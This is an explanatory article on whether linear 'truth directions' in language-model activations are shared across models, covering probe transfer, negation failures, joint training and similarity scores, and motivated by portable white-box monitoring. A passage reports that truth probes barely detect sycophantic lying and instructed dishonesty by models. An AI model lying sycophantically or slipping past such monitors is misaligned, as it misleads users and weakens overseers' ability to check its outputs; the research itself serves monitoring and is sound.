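# Whether representations of truth converge across different language models

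## What it would mean for two models to share a representation of truth

As a large language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and a simple classifier can often separate true sentences from false ones using those numbers. Researchers have found this kind of signal in models from several companies, with different sizes and training data. It is harder to determine whether the signal in one model corresponds to the signal in another, partly because "corresponds" can mean several things and no single method tests all of them.

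A shared representation of truth would be useful for monitoring. A classifier that reads truth from inside a model could flag false answers as they appear, but developers normally have to build a new one for each model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out that a new model may need new labelled examples, a new choice of layer, and another round of fitting and validation. If every model represented truth in the same way, developers could build and validate one classifier and use it on all of them. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, grant that retraining on the new model takes few resources and is usually preferable when the original labelled texts are available. They argue for transfer when those texts have been deleted, must be kept private, or never belonged to the developer.

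### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 to 48 of them in the six mid-sized models that Alpman and Altun compared. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so at any point a token's vector is the original plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

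An activation is the value of that running vector at one layer and one token. In a model of width 4,096, it is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers studying truth usually take the activation at the last token of a statement or at the full stop after it, because by then the model has processed all of it.

### Reading truth with a linear probe

"Truth" has a narrow meaning in most of this research. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) restricted it to the truth or falsehood of simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false). Marks and Tegmark left out opinions, deception and answers to questions.

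Given a set of such statements with labels, a linear probe is a direction $w$ in the space of activations. The probe's score for an activation $h$ is the dot product $w \cdot h$, and a good truth probe gives true statements higher scores than false ones. The direction is then a truth direction. The easiest way to get one is to average the activations on true statements, average those on false statements, and subtract:

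$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

This is the mean-difference probe, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean and others call mean-shift. It involves no search. Logistic regression, the common alternative, searches for the direction that best separates the two groups in the training data, and often finds a different one.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1, while a score well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were almost perfect on plain factual statements from layer 4 onward, but scored close to 0 at layers 4 to 10 on the same statements with a "not" in them. These probes separated the negated statements cleanly but in the wrong order,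 so the feature they had found cannot have been truth.

When a probe moves between models, the natural question is how much of its performance survives the move. A native probe is one trained on the model under test. A transferred probe comes from another model and uses no truth labels from the new one. Retention compares them:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{native}} - 0.5}$$

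Suppose model B's own probe scores 0.90 on B, and a probe carried over from model A scores 0.80. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) subtracts 0.5 from both scores before dividing, so that a carried probe at chance gets zero. Retention is then 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. Dividing the raw scores would overstate retention at 89%, and even a carried probe that guessed at random would get 56%.

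Retention figures need careful reading because the ratio shifts toward 1 when native probes score near the maximum. Sadeghi and Becker's transferred probes kept 81–91% by this formula, but only 65–79% on a scale that measures the distance between the two groups' scores relative to their spread. Retention also depends on which native probe is used for comparison. Alpman and Altun's transferred mean-difference probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. This is 86% retention against the target model's own mean-difference probe and 74% against its own logistic probe.

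### Why two models' numbers do not line up

The angle between two models' truth directions is often undefined, because calculating it requires a dot product, and both vectors in a dot product must have the same number of entries. Among the models Bakker and Louizos used, for example, Qwen2.5-3B has a width of 2,048 and Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096.

Even when two models have the same width, their truth directions can't be compared directly, because the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a toy model of width two has the truth direction (1, 0). Rotating everything by 90 degrees turns that direction into (0, 1). The dot product of the two directions is zero, so they look unrelated, yet the two networks give the same output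 on every input. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that this symmetry also holds for full transformers once one rewrites their normalization layers in a suitable form. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies small models, proposes that separately trained transformers of one architecture compute the same function up to such a rotation. That hypothesis does not apply to models of different families, because they have no common architecture.

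Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates have special significance in practice, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. This makes some coordinates special within a model, but it gives no reason to expect coordinate 700 of one model to match coordinate 700 of another. The scale of activations can also differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary per coordinate among statements with the same label, and got about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model.

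So any comparison needs either a quantity that rotation leaves alone, or a map between the two spaces.

### Five things "the same" can mean

The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* argues that most disputes in this area are over which level of description counts as "the same", and not over the facts. For truth there are at least five claims in play. Roughly from weak to strong:

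1. Truth can be read out of both models. To test this, train a native probe on each.
2. Both models arrange statements in similar patterns of distance. If "Paris is in France" lies closer to "Rome is in Italy" than to "Paris is in Japan" in one model, it does in the other. Similarity scores test this, among them centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis, which compare the two models' tables of similarities or distances.
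3. A direction from one model, suitably mapped, separates true from false in the other. The map can be a fitted one, such as the rotation known as a Procrustes map, or researchers can describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of texts that both models process. Retention measures the result.
4. The direction plays the same causal part in both models. The tests intervene: steering adds the direction to a model's activations and checks whether its behaviour changes, and model stitching feeds one model's activations into the later layers of another.
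5. Both models return the same verdicts on the same statements, mistakes included. The test is to count agreements, item by item.

Evidence for one of these often gets cited as evidence for another, and the inferences mostly fail.

Being able to read truth out of both models is nearly a precondition for the other kinds of sharing, but it doesn't involve comparing the models. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four standards for treating an internal signal as a belief (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) and argues that accuracy alone is not enough, even within one model. Bakker and Louizos found that probes transferred between models on average kept at least 85% of above-chance AUROC across their monitoring tasks, but that transfer could fail even when a probe trained on the target model read the property well.

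Comparing the patterns of distance within each model avoids the problem of arbitrary axes, because rotations preserve distances and angles, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey of such measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) quotes a researcher who calls this "the similarity of similarities". But distances reflect everything a model encodes, including topic, length, grammar and language, and truth may be one direction among thousands. Two models could both group statements about cities separately from statements about arithmetic, represent truth entirely differently, and still get a high score. Alpman and Altun similarly found that a better overall match between models did not bring a better match on the directions that mattered. Their flexible maps matched activations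 on ordinary sentences more closely than a plain rotation did, but probes transferred less well through them.

A successful transfer is more specific to truth, but it also does not show that two representations are identical. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text with no truth labels, so a direction mapped from one model to another can work only if the map happens to pair the directions along which the two models encode the concept. They state that this tests only what the direction does in the second model.

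A direction can accurately separate true statements from false ones without being one that the model uses. Marks and Tegmark gave a model a Spanish–English word pair, asked for TRUE or FALSE, and added a truth direction to the activations of false statements to see whether the answer changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions taken from statements about cities, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap when they transferred mean-difference directions for truthfulness and sentiment from each of three models to the others. The transferred directions had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own direction. In 11 of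 12 cases, this was smaller than the share of classification performance that the transferred probe kept, though they note that imperfect maps between the models may explain part of the loss.

The claim about verdicts differs from the others because it concerns what a model has learned, not only how it encodes it. Two models might have perfectly matching truth directions and still disagree about the date of an obscure battle because their training data differed. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar for a related property, whether a model fails to answer a question correctly. Probes carried from one model to another kept 89–96% of the native probes' above-chance performance, but the models agreed only moderately in which questions they failed (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Alpman and Altun found much less agreement,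 a kappa of 0.26, in which prompts lead a model to abandon its answer and side with the user.

Agreement on verdicts is also weak evidence of a shared representation when the statements are easy. If two models are each right 98% of the time, they must agree on at least 96% of statements, however they represent truth internally. Only their verdicts on hard statements, and especially their shared mistakes, provide much evidence.

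Even complete agreement would not settle how the models represent anything. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for simple linear networks with two layers. The first layer turns an input $x$ into a hidden representation $h = W_1 x$, and the second turns that into an output $W_2 h$. Now pick any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output is

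$$W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x,$$

exactly as before, but the hidden representation has become $Qh$. If $Q$ is a rotation, the distances between inputs survive. If it stretches some axes and shrinks others, they do not. To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues took a network that solves a task about categories of items and chose weights that arrange its hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. The freedom has limits, since networks that have to tolerate noise in their weights must use representations that reflect the task. Their simulations suggest the same holds for nonlinear networks, which are still far simpler than language models.

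The same construction shows that the list above is not strictly ordered by strength. If the second network's hidden representation is $Qh$, then a linear map that undoes $Q$ transfers every direction perfectly, including a truth direction, even though the two networks' distance patterns can be very different. A Procrustes map, which can only rotate and reflect, would do worse on the same pair of networks, so a transfer may fail because of the type of map used.

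### Sharing and convergence

All five claims describe two models at one point in time. If any of them holds, the models share a representation of truth in that sense. Convergence means that this sharing increases as models become more capable. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that representations in general converge in this way.

Convergence means that sharing increases as models become more capable, so it can't be inferred from the current level of sharing alone. Sharing might already be high among small models and stay flat in stronger ones, or it might be low today and rising. Sadeghi and Becker compared three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. That is enough to measure sharing, but a few models of similar ability at one date can't show a trend, which would require the same measurement on a series of weaker and stronger models.

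A score that rises with model size may not mean that representations of truth are converging. One problem, raised in Quanta Magazine's article, is that stronger models trained on the same data may grow alike because they are better at picking up the quirks of that data. A second problem is specific to truth. In Marks and Tegmark's study, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. If smaller models have no general truth direction yet, they have less to share, and the score may rise because each larger model has acquired such a direction on its own, not because the models' directions have become more similar. Retention partly corrects for this because it divides by the native probe's performance, but only if the native probe also measures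 truth in the small models.

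## How truth is represented inside a single model

Two models can share a truth direction only if each has one, and researchers still disagree about whether a single model does. A probe trained on one kind of statement nearly always works on more statements of that kind but often fails on other kinds. A direction that works only for statements about cities, for example, is not a general representation of truth.

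### The first transfer tests

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one kind of statement and scored them on others. They used templates to write statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger. They then added versions containing "not", and versions that joined two city statements with "and" or "or". They used only LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

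*The Geometry of Truth* swapped activations between prompts to find out which ones to read. One prompt ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. The experiment replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true, and checked whether the model's answer moved toward TRUE. Some of the activations that affected the answer seemed to encode the city or the answer the model was about to give. The others were at the end of the statement and its full stop, and the paper's probes read these.

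Probes transferred well between datasets in the two larger models. A probe trained on number comparisons, using both "larger" and "smaller", labelled statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy, although the two datasets share almost no vocabulary. A control probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did poorly. Probes on the 7-billion-parameter model generalized less well, and that model's activations for number statements clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared.

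The same year, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt earlier probes, including one that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to detect false sentences, and found that they failed when "not" was added to the same facts. A probe that detects truth should still work on these sentences, because "not" reverses the truth of a sentence without requiring any new knowledge. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) puts the drop in accuracy at roughly 20%. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) adds that the probes failed even when the training data included negated sentences.

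### Why "not" can turn a probe backwards

*Truth is Universal* (2024), by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. The first is a general truth direction, along which true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". The second is a polarity-dependent direction, along which true and false statements swap sides when "not" appears.

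A little algebra shows what this does to a probe. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that, apart from noise, an activation is

$$h = m_p + t\,g + t\,p\,f,$$

where $g$ is the general truth term, $f$ is the term that flips sign under "not", and $m_p$ is everything that does not depend on truth. Affirmative statements then differ by truth along $g + f$, and negated statements along $g - f$. A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements is

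$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}} = 2(g + f).$$

On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus the average score of the false ones is

$$w \cdot 2(g - f) = 4\,(g+f)\cdot(g-f) = 4\left(|g|^2 - |f|^2\right).$$

The cross terms cancel, so the angle between $g$ and $f$ does not matter. If the flipping term is longer than the general one, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the two are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe is at chance.

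Take $g = (1, 0)$ and $f = (0, 2)$, and rescale the probe to $(1, 2)$:

| Statement | True? | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe is perfect on the affirmative pair and exactly wrong on the negated pair.

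The product $tp$ in the flipping term is 1 for both sentences about France and −1 for both about Japan, so it indicates whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that a feature like "close association" could mislead probes in this way.

The same algebra accounts for a pattern in the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. Further on, the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. These directions are $g + f$ and $g - f$, and their dot product is $|g|^2 - |f|^2$. If the flipping term $f$ is larger in early layers and the general term $g$ later overtakes it, the dot product goes from negative through zero to positive.

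A training set with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements can fix this, because the flipping terms average out and the probe becomes $2g$. The probe then works on both kinds of statement, unless $g$ and $f$ overlap so much that $|g \cdot f|$ exceeds $|g|^2$. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training set helped, mostly on negated Spanish translations. But this fix works only if the model has a general term $g$. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even with negated sentences in the training data, which could mean that their model had little or no $g$ at the layer they probed.

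Bürger and colleagues found their two directions in more than one model. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a truth subspace shared across several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. "Shared" here means that each model has a plane in which statements are arranged this way, which is a weaker claim than saying that one model's plane maps onto another's.

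### Whether the layer or the model is to blame

The general and flipping directions explain different amounts of truth-related variance at different layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured both in Llama-3.1-8B, using city statements. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the flipping direction, whose share was declining.

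This fits the earlier result that early-layer probes ranked negated statements backwards. In the middle layers, where the general direction becomes dominant, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. This evidence suggests that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it stores truth.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the model instead. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models of increasing capability, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version.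 From the 13-billion-parameter chat model upward, the four types of probe tested performed almost the same. The researchers conclude that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, so no probe could have found one.

A control experiment tested whether the probes were creating the signal. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals. On the trained model, they all scored 1.0.

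The trend with capability is suggestive, but scoring above 0.5 is a weak test, and Bao and colleagues probed each model at only one layer. For the two Llama-3.1-8B models they used layer 12 or 13, which is about where the general and flipping terms are equal. A probe at that depth should score close to chance on negated statements, slightly above on some topics and slightly below on others, so four successes out of six is about what one would expect. The same models might well pass on all six a few layers later.

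Results from smaller models also cast doubt on a link with capability. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes transferred well among plain, negated and joined city statements in all four instruction-tuned models it tested, which came from the Llama and Gemma families. The smallest has about 2 billion parameters, fewer than Llama-2-7B, which failed all of Bao and colleagues' tests. But the smaller model is newer and may be more capable despite its size, so a link with capability could still exist. Settling this would require running the negation test at every layer in both weak and strong models.

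### One truth direction or many

Azizian and colleagues made much larger changes than adding "not", using seven question-answering datasets that covered trivia, general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology, simple arithmetic and harder word problems. They had three models answer the questions, labelled each answer right or wrong, and trained a separate logistic probe for each dataset. Truth here means whether the model's own answer is correct, rather than whether a statement it reads is true.

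Probes transferred among the factual recall datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. The biology and mathematics probes transferred especially poorly. Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' directions within each model. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the most similar pair, above 0.7, also transferred well. When they forced each probe to use only a few coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15% of those coordinates. They conclude that truth directions depend on the task and are close to orthogonal.

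"Orthogonal" is a strong word for directions whose cosine may be 0.3 or 0.4, since two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of the paper's main model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The larger problem is that the ordinary cosine is a poor way to compare probes, because it counts directions along which the activations don't vary. For example, if activations vary only along the first of two coordinates, the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) rank every input identically, yet their cosine is −0.98.

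Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine with the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations in the test set:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The weighted cosine gives almost no weight to directions in which the activations barely vary. In the toy example it is 1. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. They then compared each probe's AUROC on a test dataset with its similarity to the probe trained on that dataset. The weighted cosine predicted the AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

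That figure is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data (their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations). If the native probe is nearly perfect, as it was on all of these datasets, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with it has to be good too. Calculating the weighted cosine also requires a native probe, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Still, it shows that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence for separate truth directions. The drop in performance that Azizian and colleagues measured is much better evidence.

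Ying and colleagues' own tests had mixed results. They wrote or adapted five kinds of statements: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind also worked on the other four.

The same probes were nearly useless on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model answered a science question on its own, then again after a self-described expert had endorsed one option. Changing its answer to agree counted as a lie. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this second kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance. It had apparently learned to detect whether the model was doing what the user expected, which in that dataset meant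 saying something false.

Their explanation is that a model contains truth directions that range from general ones, which work for all kinds of truth, to narrow ones, which work for only one. To look for the narrow ones, they found directions that worked across many kinds of truth, removed them from the activations, and trained new probes on what was left. These probes were still accurate on the kind of statement they were trained on, but close to chance on the others.

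The direction that encodes truth can depend on a task's difficulty as well as its subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. If the list has two cities, the model can simply check both. A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82, so truth was readable on the longer lists, but along a different direction. Even probes trained and tested on lists of the same length got worse once the list reached three cities, when the model has to count.

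The truth direction can also change with the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on bare factual statements were almost orthogonal to probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" Changing the wording of that question made little difference. This comparison uses ordinary cosines, which have the weakness described above, but performance also dropped sharply at some layers. Schouten and colleagues placed related sentences before the test sentence in Llama-2 and OLMo models. Probe scores responded to relevant context, as they should, but often shifted with irrelevant context too.

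### What joint training recovers

The main reply to these failures is that a probe trained on a single dataset is poorly suited to finding a general direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA. It was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained probes on more than 40 datasets and tested them on types of task missing from the training set, accuracy rose to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the amount of data, and about ten examples per dataset were enough.

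The additive picture from the negation case shows why variety would help. Suppose truth in dataset $i$ lies along $g + s_i$, where $g$ is common to all datasets and $s_i$ is peculiar to one. Let the peculiar parts be orthogonal to $g$ and to each other, and three times as long as $g$. Two single-dataset probes then have a cosine of only

$$\frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2 + |s|^2} = \frac{1}{10},$$

and each has a cosine of 0.32 with $g$. Now average the probes from 40 datasets. The common part keeps its full length, while the peculiar parts shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{40}$, and the cosine with $g$ rises to 0.90. More examples from one dataset would do nothing of the kind, since they only pin down $g + s_i$ more precisely. The numbers are invented, but they show that probes can be nearly orthogonal to each other even though every one of them contains the same general direction.

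Joint training can also succeed without any general direction. If $g$ is zero, the average still contains a piece of every $s_i$, so the joint probe still separates true from false on every dataset in its training mix. It falls to chance only on new datasets, so tests on held-out datasets matter most. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their kinds of truth and lying, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Because every kind they tested was also in the training data, this result could come from a blend of narrow directions. They raise this possibility themselves, but still take the result as proof that a general direction exists.

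Azizian and colleagues found signs of such a blend. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets performed about the same as the sum of the seven separate probes. When they left one dataset out of training, performance on it dropped substantially. Even the best combination they found of the other six directions, chosen using labels from the omitted dataset, did worse than the probe trained on that dataset alone.

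Cho and colleagues got better results from a similar test. Across eight models, probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. They then trained probes on several datasets at once, excluding the one being tested. In the five instruction-tuned models, which have 1 to 7 billion parameters, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. In the three GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019, it stayed close to chance. The GPT-2 models are all smaller than the other five and not instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

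The results may differ because the probes had to classify different kinds of answers. Liu and colleagues, like Cho and colleagues, gave models prepared answers, and many of the wrong ones contained errors the model could recognize. Azizian and colleagues used answers that the models had produced themselves. A model's own mistakes tend to be about things it does not know, so it may not represent them as false. A probe would then have to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could easily differ between biology and arithmetic. No one has tested this explanation by running both kinds of answers through the same probes.

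The held-out results support a common component in instruction-tuned models, along with narrower components that are often larger. They do not support a single truth direction that any good dataset would reveal. Liu and colleagues' 70% accuracy is also too low to be reliable. Their probe read the outputs of selected attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) from several layers at once, so it does not correspond to one direction in the residual stream.

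It is also unclear whether models use the general component. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with both kinds of direction and measured how strongly it preferred the correct answer to a factual question over a plausible wrong one. Most of the narrow directions raised this preference, by 0.05 on average in log-probability, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction had been fitted partly to sycophancy, which had little to do with the questions.

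### Structure and failures that recur

Much of this holds across models. Cho and colleagues studied 11 models from five families (GPT-2, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma), with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. In every model, the probe did best when the researchers first reduced the activations to between two and eight dimensions chosen to track correctness, and adding more dimensions made it worse. In GPT-2, for example, the probe's score fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. With those few dimensions, the probe could classify an answer just by comparing its activation's distance to the average for correct answers and the average for incorrect ones. In the eight models with at least a billion parameters, the probe worked best at a layer between 46% and 75% of the way through the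 network.

Extra dimensions hurt partly because a probe with few labels starts fitting noise. The best number of dimensions, here two to eight, therefore depends on how much labelled data there is and is not a count of truth features. In a separate causal test on five of the models, Cho and colleagues looked for the smallest set of dimensions that would flip the predicted label when swapped between a correct and an incorrect answer. One to five dimensions gave the best results.

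The failures also recur across models. Azizian and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen, Phi and Llama models, with even lower cosines outside their main model. The difficulty with counting appeared in all four Llama and Gemma models. Cho and colleagues' probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of right and wrong answers based on passages, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99.

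Some of the probe failures that recur across models probably come from the data, since the researchers used the same datasets on every model. If true answers in one dataset differ from false ones in some incidental way, and the difference is reversed in another dataset, a probe trained on one will fail on the other for any competent model. Similar failures are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem that models represent truth alike.

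Model families also differ. Asking a model to judge correctness helped arithmetic probes transfer to factual statements in the Llama models, but in the Gemma models it mostly helped the counting probes. Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, also changes how models represent truth. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters), but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, post-training had this effect only when the probes used stronger regularization, which keeps their weights small. If companies post-train their models differently, two chat models could represent truth less similarly than their base models do.

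Cho and colleagues also tried moving probes directly from one model to another. A probe trained on GPT-2 scored 0.59 on the next larger GPT-2 model, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on that larger model, and a probe moved in the opposite direction scored at chance. When they projected GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B to the same number of dimensions and moved probes between them, scores were between 0.44 and 0.48. They conclude that models share the form of the encoding but not the parameters of any particular probe. Because each model's axes are arbitrary, probes moved without a fitted map between the two spaces would fail in this way even if the underlying representations matched perfectly.

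## Measuring the similarity of whole representations

Similarity scores compare how two models arrange their representations of the same texts, without mapping one model's representations onto the other's. Most claims that AI models are converging rely on such scores, though whether the texts are true may have little effect on the scores.

### Three similarity scores

To compare two models, researchers can run both on the same $n$ texts and record one activation per text from a chosen layer in each model. The table $X$ holds model A's activations, with one row per text, and $Y$ holds model B's. The rows of $X$ and $Y$ may have different lengths, but a table of similarities between the texts is $n \times n$ for either model, so the two similarity tables can be compared entry by entry.

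Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and even species. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, use a version based on cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations. They compute this distance $d$ for every pair of texts in each model, then take the Spearman correlation $\rho$, which depends only on the order of the distances:

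$$\text{RSA} = \rho\big(\{d_A(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_B(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

Suppose the pairwise distances among three texts are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 in model A, and 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 for the same pairs in model B. The pairs have the same order in both models, so RSA is 1, even though the distances are not proportional.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes the size of the similarities into account as well. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. First subtract the average activation from every row of $X$ and $Y$. Then take the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives the tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables, with each treated as one long vector:

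$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The form on the right uses covariances between coordinates and is easier to calculate by hand.

Rotating model A's activations by a matrix $Q$ doesn't change CKA, because $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change it either, since the constant cancels. Stretching some axes more than others does change the score, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted it to. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations when each text has at least as many coordinates as there are texts (and the activations are linearly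 independent). With 1,000 statements and a width of 4,096, such a score would be useless. But sensitivity to stretching also means that CKA can be low for two networks that differ only by a stretch, like the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, which compute the same function.

The third score is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each text $i$, find the $k$ texts closest to it in model A, $N_k^A(i)$, and the $k$ closest in model B, $N_k^B(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

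$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) chose this score, with $k = 10$, for *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* after finding only a very weak trend with CKA. They argue that models may not need to agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

| | RSA | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
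|---|---|---|---|
| Changes if one model's activations rotate | No | No | No |
| Changes if all activations grow by the same factor | No | No | No |
| Changes if distances keep their order but not their proportions | No | Yes | No |
| Depends on pairs of texts that are far apart | Yes | Yes | No |

Two models can give every input the same nearest neighbours and still get a low CKA score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about convergence to studies reaching opposite conclusions about the same models because their scores require different amounts of agreement between representations.

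### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, with different objectives, or from different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are both shadows of one world, and a model that learns enough from either will end up with the same representation of it. The paper suggests that larger models and broader training increase this convergence and that, if so, models should also hallucinate less as they grow.

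Huh and colleagues' first piece of evidence comes from 78 vision models, which they grouped by how many of 19 image tasks each could solve. The models that solved more tasks had more neighbours in common with one another, while the weaker models' representations varied more.

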